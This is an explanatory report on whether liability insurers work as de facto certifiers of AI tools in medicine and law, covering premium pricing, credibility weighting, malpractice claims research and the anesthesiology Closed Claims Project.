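# Liability insurers as de facto certifiers of AI systems in professional use

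## What liability insurers decide, and when their decision works as a certificate

Professional liability insurance, which doctors and lawyers usually call malpractice insurance, pays for claims that a professional's work harmed a client or patient. Few doctors or lawyers could work for long without it, so an insurer that turns down a surgeon has much the same effect as a licensing board that refuses a license, although the insurer has no legal power to decide who may operate. A *de facto certifier* is a body like this, which has no official authority to approve people or products but can keep a person from working or a product from being used by refusing them. AI systems now do some of these professionals' work, such as reading scans and drafting contracts, and insurers have to decide how to treat them too.

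Suppose a radiology clinic tells its insurer that it wants to buy an AI system that flags bleeding in the brain on head scans. If the insurer does nothing, the existing policy would probably cover the software's mistakes simply because nobody thought to mention AI when writing it (*silent cover*). The insurer could instead exclude AI from the policy. Or it could ask how the clinic tested the software and who reviews the output, and then quote a higher premium or agree only if a radiologist still reads every scan. How far the clinic's managers would be right to treat a yes as proof that the software is good enough, or a no as proof that it isn't, depends first on what an insurer is deciding when it says yes.

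### How liability insurance works

An insurer can predict its losses by pooling many similar risks, any one of which could ruin a single clinic. Suppose each of 1,000 clinics has a 1 in 100 chance of facing a $500,000 claim this year. An uninsured clinic will most likely pay nothing, but it could owe the full $500,000. An insurer that covers all 1,000 should expect about ten claims, or $5 million, which is $5,000 per clinic. It charges each clinic a *premium* that covers this amount plus expenses and profit, perhaps $6,500. In roughly nineteen years out of twenty, the number of claims will be between 4 and 16. With 100,000 such clinics, the insurer should expect 1,000 claims, and the equivalent range is about 940 to 1,060, so the variation falls from 60 percent above or below the expected number to about 6 percent. This assumes that the claims are independent, meaning that a claim against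 one clinic doesn't make claims against others more likely, which may not be true of a thousand clinics running the same AI model.

The policy divides each loss between clinic and insurer. A *deductible* is the first part of the loss, which the clinic pays. With a $25,000 deductible and a $500,000 settlement, the insurer pays $475,000. A *limit* is the most the insurer will pay, so a $1.4 million award against a clinic with a $1 million limit leaves the clinic to pay $400,000. An *exclusion* removes a kind of loss from coverage. If the policy excludes claims arising from AI and the software misses a bleed, the clinic may have to pay the whole award. Insurers also buy their own insurance, called *reinsurance*. The insurer of the 1,000 clinics might pay a reinsurer to cover whatever it owes beyond $10 million in a year.

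The bargain has two standing weaknesses, and both come from what the insurer can't see. *Adverse selection* is the tendency of riskier applicants to buy more cover when the insurer can't tell them apart from the rest: a clinic that has noticed its software missing bleeds has the best reason to ask for a $5 million limit. *Moral hazard* is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss, as when a fully covered radiologist stops looking twice at scans the software has cleared. According to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the size of the moral hazard depends mainly on the policy limit, because more cover leaves the policyholder with less to lose. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, one of the first specialist insurers of AI.)

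Insurers try to deal with both through *underwriting*, which means deciding whether to cover an applicant, at what price and on what terms. Besides deductibles, Trout lists tools such as premiums that fit the individual risk, monitoring, refusal to cover an applicant, and conditions on how the policyholder works. An insurer can also refuse to pay a claim if the policyholder broke the terms.

Insurers need information to make any of these decisions. For a surgeon, the underwriter has a *claims history*, the record of past claims against that surgeon. For a clinic's new software there may be no such record, and the underwriter often doesn't know the clinic uses it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, describes insurers who cannot tell which models their clients run, what the clients use them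 for, or whether the safeguards clients describe exist. The paper cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, in which generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of insurability outright: the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and the gap between what the client knows and what the insurer knows.

### Three conditions

An insurer's decision works as a certificate only if three things are true.

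1. *Necessity.* The professional or firm needs cover in order to work, because the law, a hospital or a client demands it.
2. *Sorting.* The insurer refuses some applicants or charges them more.
3. *Accuracy.* The refusals and prices follow real differences in safety.

Necessity is the easiest condition to find. Some American states require doctors to carry malpractice insurance, and hospitals commonly ask for proof of it before a doctor may treat patients there. Elsewhere, contracts have the same effect. CSIS says business customers routinely turn away suppliers who can't prove they have the relevant cover. It argues that for many businesses, perhaps most, an activity that nobody will insure is in practice forbidden.

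The clinic must have malpractice cover for its radiologists, but that requirement doesn't necessarily extend to its AI software. If the insurer excludes AI and renews everything else, the clinic still has a valid policy to show the hospital, and it can run the scan reader at its own risk. The exclusion keeps the software out of use only if the clinic is unwilling to carry that risk, or if the hospital or client starts asking specifically about AI cover.

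The need for insurance can stop a business from operating whether or not the activity is safe, as an example that CSIS takes from oil shipping shows. Tankers need liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil terminals. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's exports fell steeply, although the ships were as seaworthy as before. In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz also disappeared, but this time ships faced missiles, drones and mines. A shipowner refused cover would have stayed in port in either year, but the refusal would have been good evidence that the voyage was dangerous only in 2026.

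Sorting fails if the insurer treats every system alike. An insurer that covers every scan reader at one price, or excludes them all, gives the clinic no reason to prefer a good one. Much of the American market may be heading toward exclusion. CSIS cites an April 2026 report in The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses from corporate policies. By CSIS's own account, most existing policies still cover AI, though many insurers have secured the option to stop. CSIS therefore seems to go too far, for now, in calling insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States, one that currently regulates by withdrawing. If insurers do exclude AI across the board, they will slow adoption without certifying any system.

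Accuracy is the hardest condition to meet, and even a competent, honest insurer can fail to meet it. An insurer wants to predict what it will pay, which is roughly the chance that the software harms a patient, times the chance that the patient sues and wins, times the award up to the policy limit. Of these, only the chance of harm and, to some extent, the size of the award depend on safety. If the software misses a bleed and the family never connects the harm with the software, the insurer pays nothing. An insurer with a $1 million limit pays no more for a $50 million loss than for a $1 million loss, apart from legal fees. Premiums that closely track claims can therefore still be only a rough measure of safety.

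Competition can also make an insurer's decision to offer coverage a less reliable sign of safety. Trout gives examples from both sides of the long scholarly debate over "regulation by insurance". Some insurers have audited their clients and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced risks to gain market share or nudged clients into superficial compliance.

Insurers can also take a long time to learn what to measure. Massachusetts made car liability insurance compulsory in 1927, and nearly every other state eventually did the same. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced vehicle design for decades, was founded only in 1959. Massachusetts drivers had to carry insurance for more than 30 years before insurers had that kind of evidence about cars.

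### Licences, product approvals and paid auditors

A public licence and an insurer's approval draw on different sources of authority. A state medical board applies published rules and answers yes or no, and a doctor it turns down can appeal. An insurer can answer with a price and reconsider every year at renewal. It can therefore respond to a new technology faster than most boards, but it owes the public much less. CSIS, which wants insurers to do more of this work, admits some discomfort that they answer to no electorate and have no duty to weigh anything beyond their own losses. It also notes that the state officials who supervise insurers look after solvency and consumer protection but don't generally direct which risks insurers take on. CSIS replies that legislation has often proved impossible to pass or was out of date by the time it passed.

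Product approval is narrower than either. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that meets the definition of a medical device, and not all AI in health care does (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The clinic's scan reader would fall under the FDA, but a program that drafts the clinic's appointment letters probably would not. The clinic's insurer is exposed to both, because a letter with the wrong instructions can hurt someone. The FDA considers the scan reader as a product, while the insurer has to consider how this clinic's radiologists use it, including at the end of a night shift.

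Private standards sometimes become public ones. Fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them. According to CSIS, governments almost always adopt them, because insurers grade how rigorously each community enforces its codes and set prices accordingly.

Auditors and insurers are both private firms that inspect a client for money, but they differ in who pays for a mistake. A firm that wants its AI system audited chooses the auditor and pays the fee. If the report is too favorable, the people who relied on it suffer first. The auditor may lose its reputation or a lawsuit, but only later, if at all. An insurer that approves a faulty AI scan reader has promised in advance to pay for the bleeds the system misses, which is the best reason to take an insurer's opinion seriously.

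An insurer's financial stake in its decision doesn't guarantee careful judgment, though. Its income also comes from the client it is judging, and a client who dislikes its questions can move to a rival that asks fewer. The insurer's stake is also capped at the policy limit. And malpractice claims can take years to arrive, so an underwriter who accepts every applicant may look successful until they do.

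### Who can be sued when the software is wrong

An insurer pays only when its policyholder is liable, so which insurer has a reason to care about the software depends on the law. If the clinic's scan-reading software misses a bleed, the patient might sue the radiologist, the clinic that employs the radiologist (the *deployer*, in AI policy terms), or the company that built the software (the *developer*). The usual claim against the radiologist or the clinic is negligence, meaning that the care fell below what a reasonable professional would have given and that this harmed the patient.

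Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says in Tanner's *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (2026) that in most US states the health care provider remains the liable party when an AI tool was involved. He also describes a standoff between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will take responsibility for *agents*, systems that act with little supervision. CSIS notes that contracts also often cap what developers will pay and leave the rest to the deployer.

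Having the software may even make a radiologist easier to sue. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave mock jurors a case very like the clinic's, in which a radiologist saw no brain bleed on a scan and the patient suffered permanent damage. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that when AI had flagged the bleed, jurors sided with the patient 72.9 percent of the time, and 78.7 percent of the time in a second case involving a missed lung cancer. Both figures were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer jurors ruled against the doctor once they had seen the AI's error rate. Mock jurors aren't a court, but an underwriter should still consider them. A scan reader that catches bleeds radiologists miss could make patients safer and still raise the clinic's premium, because each time a radiologist wrongly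 overrules it, the patient's lawyer can find a record of it.

A developer's liability is much less clear. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't settled the question, mostly because hardly anyone has brought it to them.

One case that does get cited comes from Alabama. In 2015 a clinic there gave Joshua Sampson, 29, a set of heart tests designed by a company named HeartWise, whose advertising, according to his widow's complaint, promised proprietary algorithms. His heart ultrasound came back in the normal range, but he died that October of a congenital heart condition. In an account of the doctors' campaign for a liability shield, Bettelheim writes that the developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final decisions to doctors. But according to Justia's *Alabama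 Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, only part of the case against HeartWise failed. The court rejected the negligence claim against the company but revived a fraud claim over its advertising, along with the negligence claims against the clinic and two doctors. The opinion, on FindLaw, shows that the court revived the claims against the clinic and the doctors on procedural grounds, because they had never asked the trial court to dismiss them. The ruling therefore did not decide whether the doctors were negligent, and it is a weak precedent for anyone pricing the risk of a tool that reads scans.

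In November 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' group, called for laws that shield doctors who use an AI product as intended and require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the association also opposes contract clauses that make customers cover a vendor's legal costs. If legislatures adopted these proposals, the decision about the scan reader would move from the clinic's insurer to the developer's. The developer's insurer could examine the software far more closely but would know much less about how clinic staff use it.

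The European Union is already moving some of the risk to developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable, without proof of fault, when a defect injures someone or damages private property or data. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, but member states are passing their national laws at different speeds. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished by August. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany passed its law in October, while Austria still had no government bill on 4 December.

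## How malpractice insurers price and screen doctors

An insurer can work out most of a doctor's premium without knowing how well that doctor practices medicine, even though doctors should be among the easiest people for an insurer to certify. American insurers have been pricing doctors for decades and have hundreds of thousands of past claims to work from.

### How an insurer builds a premium

An insurer starts from a *base rate*, its yearly price for a doctor in a reference specialty and a reference territory. It multiplies this by one factor for the doctor's specialty and another for the place where the doctor works, and then applies any credits and surcharges. A further adjustment depends on how many years the doctor has held the policy. With invented numbers, the sum for a surgeon in an expensive city might look like this:

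| Step | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | $10,000 |
| Specialty | × 4 | $40,000 |
| Territory | × 1.5 | $60,000 |
| Credits | × 0.9 | $54,000 |
| First year of the policy | × 0.3 | $16,200 |

*Merit Rating for Doctor Professional Liability Insurance* (Finger, 1993) reports that most insurers sort specialties into about ten price groups, because many specialties have too few doctors and claims to be priced separately. Performing a certain procedure can move a doctor into a more expensive group, but insurers usually ask only whether the doctor performs it, so a surgeon who does it ten times a year pays the same as one who does it fifty times. Insurers also adjust prices by territory to allow for differences in state law, juries, lawyers and how readily patients sue.

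The 30 percent in the last row reflects how few claims the insurer expects to cover in the first year, not the surgeon's skill. Many malpractice policies are *claims-made*, which means that they cover claims reported while the policy is in force. In the first year, the insurer pays only for injuries that happen and lead to a claim within those twelve months, and most patients take longer than that to sue. After about five years, claims are arriving from all of the surgeon's earlier work under the policy, and the premium levels off at its *mature* rate, here $54,000. A surgeon who then leaves still needs cover for claims that patients haven't yet made. Surgeons usually either buy separate *tail* cover from the old insurer, which can cost more than a full year's premium, or persuade the new insurer to cover past work. A doctor who dislikes an insurer's questions can therefore move to a rival,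 but doing so can be expensive.

The surgeon's own record may affect the premium through credits. In the typical plan that Finger describes, the insurer takes a percentage off for each year without a claim, up to a maximum after five or six years. The doctor loses the whole discount when the insurer pays a claim of more than a nuisance amount, such as $5,000. These discounts can save doctors less than they appear to, because the insurer has to raise its list price to fund them. If 90 percent of doctors get 10 percent off, the insurer has to raise its list price by 9.9 percent to collect the same money, and the doctors with clean records then pay only 1.1 percent less than the average.

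Real list prices vary far more than that. Hardiman (2026), in *For the seventh consecutive year, medical liability premiums continue to rise*, a report for the American Medical Association (AMA), gives these yearly premiums for 2025:

| Area | Internal medicine | General surgery | Obstetrics and gynecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | $8,274 | $41,775 | $49,804 |
| New Jersey | $18,410 | $63,366 | $94,640 |
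| Philadelphia | $26,542 | $102,187 | $135,974 |
| Long Island, New York | $34,178 | $155,509 | $176,358 |
| Miami | $59,736 | $243,988 | $243,988 |

Each row comes from a single insurer and leaves out individual credits and surcharges, so few doctors pay exactly these amounts. The Philadelphia figures do include a surcharge for a state compensation fund. A Miami internist, who mostly examines patients and prescribes drugs, has a higher list price than a Los Angeles obstetrician who delivers babies. Hardiman says the likely reason is that California limits what patients can recover for pain and suffering, while the other states in the comparison don't. The Los Angeles prices haven't changed since 2016. The gap between Miami and Los Angeles prices doesn't measure how safe the doctors are.

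### What an insurer can learn from one doctor's record

Few doctors face a malpractice claim in any one year. Jena, Seabury and colleagues (2011), in *Malpractice Risk According to Physician Specialty*, studied 40,916 doctors whom one large national insurer covered at some point between 1991 and 2005. In an average year, 7.4 percent of them faced a claim and 1.6 percent had a claim that ended in a payment. The yearly share facing a claim was 19.1 percent among neurosurgeons, compared with 5.2 percent among family doctors and 2.6 percent among psychiatrists. The study projected that 99 percent of doctors in the riskiest specialties and 75 percent in the safest would face at least one claim by age 65.

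Suppose a typical doctor faces 0.07 claims a year and claims arrive at random. That doctor has about a 50 percent chance of going ten years without a claim, and a doctor with twice the risk has about a 25 percent chance. If one doctor in five has the higher risk, then about one in nine of the doctors without a claim in ten years does too. An insurer that waits ten years and rewards the doctors without claims has therefore roughly halved the proportion of riskier doctors in the group it rewards.

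A doctor's claims record is less useful to underwriters at today's claim rates. In a 2024 survey, 1.8 percent of US doctors said they had been sued in the previous year, according to Henry (2026), in *For 7th straight year, medical liability insurance premiums climb*, an AMA news article. At 0.018 claims a year, an average doctor has an 84 percent chance of going ten years without a claim, and a doctor with double the risk has a 70 percent chance. If one in five doctors has double the risk, the share among those with a clean decade is still about one in six. The survey may exaggerate the decline in claims, since Jena and colleagues suspected that doctors in low-risk specialties had underreported claims in an earlier AMA survey. But Schaffer, Jena and colleagues (2017), in *Rates and characteristics of paid malpractice claims among US physicians by specialty*, also found that paid claims fell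 by more than half between the mid-1990s and 2009–2014, from 20.1 to 8.9 per 1,000 doctors a year.

Ten years without a claim is much better evidence of low risk for a neurosurgeon than for a doctor in a specialty with fewer claims. Neurosurgeons average 0.19 claims a year, so the average neurosurgeon has only about a 15 percent chance of going ten years without one, and a neurosurgeon with twice the risk has about a 2 percent chance.

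Actuaries deal with this through *credibility weighting*, which blends a doctor's own record with the record of the whole group. Finger gives the standard formula:

M = Z × (A ÷ E) + (1 − Z)

The insurer multiplies the group's premium by M. A is the number of claims the doctor had, and E is the number the insurer would expect from an average member of the group over the same period. Z, the *credibility*, is the weight the insurer gives to the doctor's own record, from 0 (ignoring the record) to 1 (ignoring the group). A common formula is Z = E ÷ (E + K). K is large if the doctors in the group are similar, because a claim is then probably bad luck, and small if they differ a lot.

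If K is 2, an invented value, and an insurer would expect 0.35 claims from the average doctor over five years, Z is 0.15. A doctor with no claims in that time gets 15 percent off, and a doctor with one claim pays 28 percent more. For a neurosurgeon, the insurer would expect close to one claim, so Z is about 0.32. A neurosurgeon with no claims gets 32 percent off, while one claim leaves the premium almost unchanged because it matches what the insurer expected.

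An AI system could build up a record much faster than this. If the 1,000 clinics in the earlier pooling example all used the same scan reader, an insurer would expect ten claims involving it in a year. With the same K, the product's own record would get a weight of 0.83 after one year, more than a neurosurgeon's could reach in an entire career. In practice the weight should be lower, because claims take years to arrive and those ten might be spread across several insurers. Finger also adds a correction for policyholders whose risk changes over time, which keeps the weight below 1 however long the record gets. Software that the developer updates every few months is an obvious candidate for that correction. The basic formula also assumes that claims are independent, which Finger notes might not be true of suits over breast implants.

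Rolph (1991), in *Merit Rating for Physicians' Malpractice Premiums*, tested how much an insurer could gain from merit rating, a form of *experience rating* that prices doctors on their own records. Using files from an insurer that covered about 70 percent of New Jersey's doctors, Rolph followed 3,099 of them from 1977 to 1984. In eight of the eleven price groups, paid claims were concentrated among particular doctors more than chance would explain. Rolph estimated that a doctor at the 75th percentile of underlying risk was between 4 and 32 times as likely to generate a paid claim as one at the 25th, depending on the group.

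These are enormous differences between doctors whom the insurer was charging the same price, but only a small part of them showed up in the doctors' records. Rolph designed a pricing plan based on five years of paid claims, which gave doctors with none discounts of 10 to 49 percent. The plan more than doubled premiums for only about half of 1 percent of doctors, who accounted for less than 2 percent of paid claims. In Rolph's example, a dermatologist who performs major surgery and has two paid claims goes from $13,000 to $24,000 a year, while an anesthesiologist with a clean record drops from $19,000 to $16,000.

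Experience rating also penalizes doctors for bad luck. In *Should medical professional liability insurance be experience rated?*, Ellis, Gallup and McGuire (1990) used four years of paid claims from New York State and reached much the same view as Rolph about the underlying differences between doctors. They found that under experience rating, some doctors would face large penalties, and doctors with the same true risk would pay different premiums.

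Insurers of the time seldom adjusted doctors' premiums even as much as the statistics would have allowed. Rolph reports that 28 of 31 doctor-owned insurers in a 1986 survey used surcharges, but underwriters mostly chose the amount by judgment, as a "slap on the wrist." Most plans surcharged fewer than 1 percent of doctors and at most doubled their premiums. Only four of the 31 used deductibles, the standard remedy for moral hazard. Insurers worried that a doctor with money at stake might want to fight a claim the insurer wanted to settle, or settle one the insurer wanted to fight.

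### Doctors with several paid claims

A record of paid claims is more informative about a doctor's future claims than a clean record is. Hyman, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims*, compared paid claims against all 881,876 US physicians in 2009–2013 with paid claims in the following five years. Of the doctors with no paid claim in the first period, 3.3 percent had one in the second, compared with 12.4 percent of those with one earlier claim, 22.4 percent of those with two, and 37 percent of those with three or more. Recent claims predicted new ones better than older claims did.

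Some of this gap must come from specialty, because a surgeon is more likely than a psychiatrist to have claims in both periods, and the national data don't record specialty. Hyman and colleagues checked this in Illinois, where they could separate high-risk specialties from the rest. Doctors with one earlier claim were still roughly three times as likely to have another in the high-risk specialties, and four times as likely in the others. They also found no sign that lawyers were targeting doctors with known claims, since the pattern was the same in states that publish paid claims and states that don't.

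In *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims*, Studdert, Bismark and colleagues (2016) examined ten years of data from the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register of malpractice payments, and found that about 1 percent of all doctors accounted for 32 percent of paid claims. A doctor with three paid claims had a 24 percent chance of another within two years. A doctor with six or more had over 12 times the risk of a doctor with one, according to Stanford Law School's *Small share of physicians account for bulk of malpractice claims* (2016). These figures make it seem that insurers could prevent much of the harm by dropping doctors with bad records.

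But the insurer learns who these doctors are only after the claims begin. Studdert and colleagues counted 66,426 paid claims against 54,099 doctors, so only 12,327 of the claims, or 19 percent, were a doctor's second or later one during the decade. An insurer that dropped every doctor after a first paid claim could have avoided only those later claims, and it would have turned away about 45,000 doctors who had no second paid claim in that time. Similarly, Hyman and colleagues found that 83 percent of the 33,589 doctors with a paid claim in 2014–2018 had none in the five years before.

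A cutoff at three or more claims would needlessly turn away far fewer doctors but also prevent far fewer claims. Studdert told Stanford Law School that insurers and hospitals could remove any doctors they identified early, "essentially making them someone else's problem," or retrain and supervise them, which he preferred.

### Do claims follow negligence?

These studies all predict claims, and claims are an unreliable guide to bad medicine. The classic evidence is from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which took a random sample of 31,429 patients hospitalized in New York in 1984. Doctors reviewed the hospital records for signs of negligent injury, and researchers matched the records against the state's malpractice claims. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) reports that eight of the 280 patients injured by negligent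 care filed a claim. When the sample is weighted to represent the state, the rate is about 1.5 percent.

At that rate, a doctor who negligently injures ten patients has about a one in seven chance of facing any claim from them. This estimate rests on only eight claims, but even at the top of the study's margin of error, the chance would be just over one in four. Most dangerous doctors would therefore look like safe ones in an insurer's files for a long time.

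Patients also file claims without evidence that malpractice injured them. Of the 51 claims in the study, reviewers found no evidence of any medical injury in 26, and evidence that malpractice had caused an injury in only nine, according to The Doctors Company's *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*. The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer with an obvious interest in the point, adds that the presence of negligence had no bearing on how a claim ended.

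That last finding probably doesn't hold more generally. Jena and colleagues cite another Harvard study, in which nearly 40 percent of claims involved no medical error. Claimants received money in 28 percent of those cases, compared with 73 percent of cases with an error. On these figures, roughly four in five paid claims involved an error. An insurer that counts only paid claims therefore has fairly good evidence against a doctor who has several, but very little in favor of a doctor who has none.

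Malpractice claims have causes other than carelessness. Rolph notes that insurers didn't record how many patients a doctor saw, so a busy surgeon could look worse than one with few patients. Hyman and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that some doctors attract claims because they communicate badly.

Even if an insurer misjudges which doctors are risky, the prospect of claims and higher premiums might make medicine safer by making all doctors more careful. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies that compared the threat of liability with the quality of care. The studies measured the threat by such things as premiums, claim rates and changes in state law. Of 20 studies of patient deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of hospital readmissions and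 avoidable admissions found evidence of a link. In obstetrics, nine studies found no significant link and seven found limited evidence of one.

The review didn't test underwriting directly, since none of these measures captures the effect of an insurer turning down a dangerous surgeon. An accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), also objects that the review grouped subtle changes in state law with quite different measures, such as premiums, and that this may have hidden real effects. The editorial adds that doctors tend to understand the law poorly and don't respond to actual differences in their liability risk. Rolph's simpler reason to expect a weak effect is essentially moral hazard, because insurance reduces the threat of liability, especially if a doctor's premium barely changes after a claim.

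The quality of care may depend less on how much money is at stake than on whether doctors know what the law, or perhaps an insurer, expects them to do. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality?*, used hospital discharge records to study changes in how states define negligence. They found signs that treatment improved when states began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards, but no evidence that it got worse when states capped damages.

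### Practice conditions, refusals and the hospital's demand for cover

Malpractice insurers sometimes tell a particular doctor how to practice. The mildest *practice condition* is a premium credit of a few percent for completing a course on, say, keeping records or talking to patients after something goes wrong. An insurer with doubts about a surgeon can send someone to review a sample of patient charts, or require a colleague to supervise the surgeon. It can also exclude a procedure, for example by covering hernia repairs but not weight-loss operations. If none of this seems enough, it can decline to renew the policy.

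Restricting a doctor's practice or requiring training or supervision is the closest malpractice insurers come to certifying individuals, and they seem to do it rarely. In the 1986 survey that Rolph reports, 87 percent of the doctor-owned insurers that replied had restricted some doctors' practices, 42 percent had required further training and 36 percent had required supervision. Together, these measures affected fewer than 1 percent of policyholders. The survey is 40 years old, and insurers may have become stricter or more lenient since then. It also covered the insurers most likely to intervene, as Rolph found that other companies made little use of such measures.

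Doctors whom ordinary insurers refuse can often still buy a policy. *Surplus lines* insurers specialize in risks that others won't take. They generally charge more and cover less, and state regulators don't approve their prices in advance. Some states also created insurers of last resort, called joint underwriting associations, during a malpractice crisis in the mid-1970s. Rolph says that since then the price of cover had been a pressing problem for doctors, but its availability had not.

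Hospitals that ask doctors for proof of insurance commonly set a minimum amount of coverage. According to Hardiman, the most common policy pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. The usual proof is a certificate that lists the insurer, dates and limits but not the price. Because malpractice insurers express most of their judgments as prices, a surgeon who pays three times the normal rate after four settlements can present much the same certificate as a colleague who has never had a claim.

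The hospital can learn about the four settlements without relying on the insurer's opinion, because it must check the National Practitioner Data Bank. Congress set up the data bank because it feared that doctors with bad records were moving between states to escape them. If the hospital turns the surgeon away because of those settlements, it is acting as the certifier in place of the insurer.

Most doctors with very bad malpractice records keep working. Stanford Health Policy's *Physicians with multiple malpractice claims are more likely to stop practicing* describes a study by Studdert, Mello and colleagues of 480,894 doctors and the 68,956 paid claims against them between 2003 and 2015. Doctors with several paid claims were no more likely than others to move elsewhere, but they were more likely to give up medicine. Still, more than 90 percent of those with five or more claims continued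 to practice. This group was also more than twice as likely as doctors with no claims to switch to solo practice, which troubled Mello because a solo doctor has fewer colleagues and administrators to notice mistakes.

Insurers were presumably covering most of these doctors. A few may have gone without cover where the law allowed it, and solo doctors who don't work in hospitals can avoid hospital rules that require it. But if insurers routinely refused doctors with five paid claims, and refusal had the same effect as losing a license, far more of them should have stopped practicing. Studdert similarly said that insurers as well as regulators should pay more attention to repeated claims.

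Insurers also have the money to compete for business now. Milliman's *MPL Insurance Industry Update* (2026) follows 194 companies that specialize in malpractice cover and collected more than $8.7 billion in premiums in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, their claims, expenses and dividends to policyholders came to 112 percent of premiums, yet they held $24.4 billion in surplus capital. Investment income can cover underwriting losses. A somewhat different group of insurers lost $712 million on underwriting in 2025 but still had $1.6 billion in net income, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best in *US MPL Insurers Face Losses as Claims Severity Rises* (2026). AM Best says that competition kept premiums from rising as fast as some insurers wanted. An insurer facing that competition has a reason to keep covering a surgeon it has doubts about if a rival would take the surgeon's business.

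*Affordability and Availability of Medical MPL Insurance* (2026), a slide presentation by the Maryland Insurance Administration, reports that the total cover available to 31 large hospital systems shrank by a third between 2020 and 2025. It also lists a series of record jury verdicts, several of them above $100 million. Over three decades, payments on behalf of doctors have become much less frequent, while the average payment has grown. Judging by the number of payments, medicine was not clearly becoming more dangerous while hospital cover became scarcer.

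A malpractice policy is therefore a weak certificate of an individual doctor's competence. The list prices in Hardiman's report range from $8,274 to $243,988, about thirtyfold, and depend entirely on specialty and location. In the plans Rolph describes, a doctor's own record could at most double the premium, and very few doctors faced that increase. Insurers sort doctors very effectively into groups by expected cost, but within a group they can identify only the few with several paid claims, and they often keep covering them.

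Rolph thought that insurers might predict claims better if they gathered more information about how each doctor practices. Application forms ask about training, procedures and past discipline, and some now ask about AI. A specialty has thousands of claims, even if a single doctor in it will never have enough for an insurer to judge. Anesthesiologists made better use of their specialty's claims when they pooled insurers' files in the Closed Claims Project to find out what was injuring their patients.

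## Anesthesiology: how pooled claims files shaped practice standards

In the early 1980s, anesthesiologists made up 3 percent of insured doctors in the United States but accounted for 11 percent of the money insurers paid for patient injuries, according to Cheney (1999), in *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project*. Several large insurers charged them five times as much as the lowest-risk doctors, a specialty factor of 5.0. By 1989 the same insurers had cut the factor to between 3.0 and 3.5, as Pierce reported in *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining*.

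People who want insurers to make AI safer often cite this case. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for AI insurance that includes a shared database of AI incidents, says that pooled malpractice data led to practices that helped cut deaths sharply. Anesthesia probably did become safer, but researchers still disagree about by how much, and the pooled files became a factor later than this account suggests.

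### Reading other people's claims

According to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *Closed Claims Study Seeks Data*, the idea of studying insurers' files came from a lawyer, who told Richard Solazzi, a trainee anesthesiologist, that the files must hold a good deal of information about what goes wrong in anesthesia. In 1984 Ellison Pierce, president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), launched several safety programs, including the Closed Claims Project to study those files. A claim is closed once it is settled, decided by a verdict or dropped by the patient.

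Serious anesthesia injuries are so rare that even a group of hospitals would struggle to study them, but the insurers already had files on them. Cheney, who directed the project, says a typical file held the hospital and anesthesia records, statements from the staff, expert reviews, summaries of sworn testimony and the cost of the settlement or award. Practicing anesthesiologists volunteered to visit each insurer, read the files and record on a standard form what had caused the injury and whether the care had been appropriate. An anesthesiologist on the project team then checked these judgments and called in a second if they looked doubtful. If disagreement remained, three anesthesiologists discussed the case.

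The database left out the names of patients, doctors, hospitals and insurers, and nobody could match an entry to its original file. The ASA paid for the entire project. By 1999 it had more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurance organizations, and the participating companies insured about 14,500 of the country's roughly 23,000 practicing anesthesiologists.

Pooling claims produced a useful finding almost at once. Among the first 900 claims, Cheney and colleagues found 14 in which a young, healthy patient's heart had suddenly stopped under spinal anesthesia. The staff had responded appropriately in every case, yet six patients died and the other eight had permanent brain damage. An insurer with only 50 of those files would most likely have had one such case or none, and so little reason to see a pattern. The project suggested that doctors give epinephrine earlier when a patient's heart rate and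 blood pressure plunge during spinal anesthesia.

A claims file can show how an injury happened but not how common such injuries are. The project's researchers knew how many patients had sued after a particular mistake, but not how many anesthetics doctors had given, so they couldn't tell whether the mistake harmed one patient in 10,000 or one in 100,000. Many injured patients never sue, as the Harvard study of New York hospitals found, and severe injuries are more likely than minor ones to lead to a claim. Cheney therefore says that closed claims are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't be used to test them.

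### What better monitoring might have prevented

Problems with breathing were the largest single cause of injury. In *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia*, Caplan, Posner and colleagues (1990) attributed 522 of 1,541 claims, or 34 percent, to them. In 85 percent of these cases the patient died or suffered brain damage, and the median payment was $200,000. The reviewers thought better monitoring would have prevented 72 percent of the injuries.

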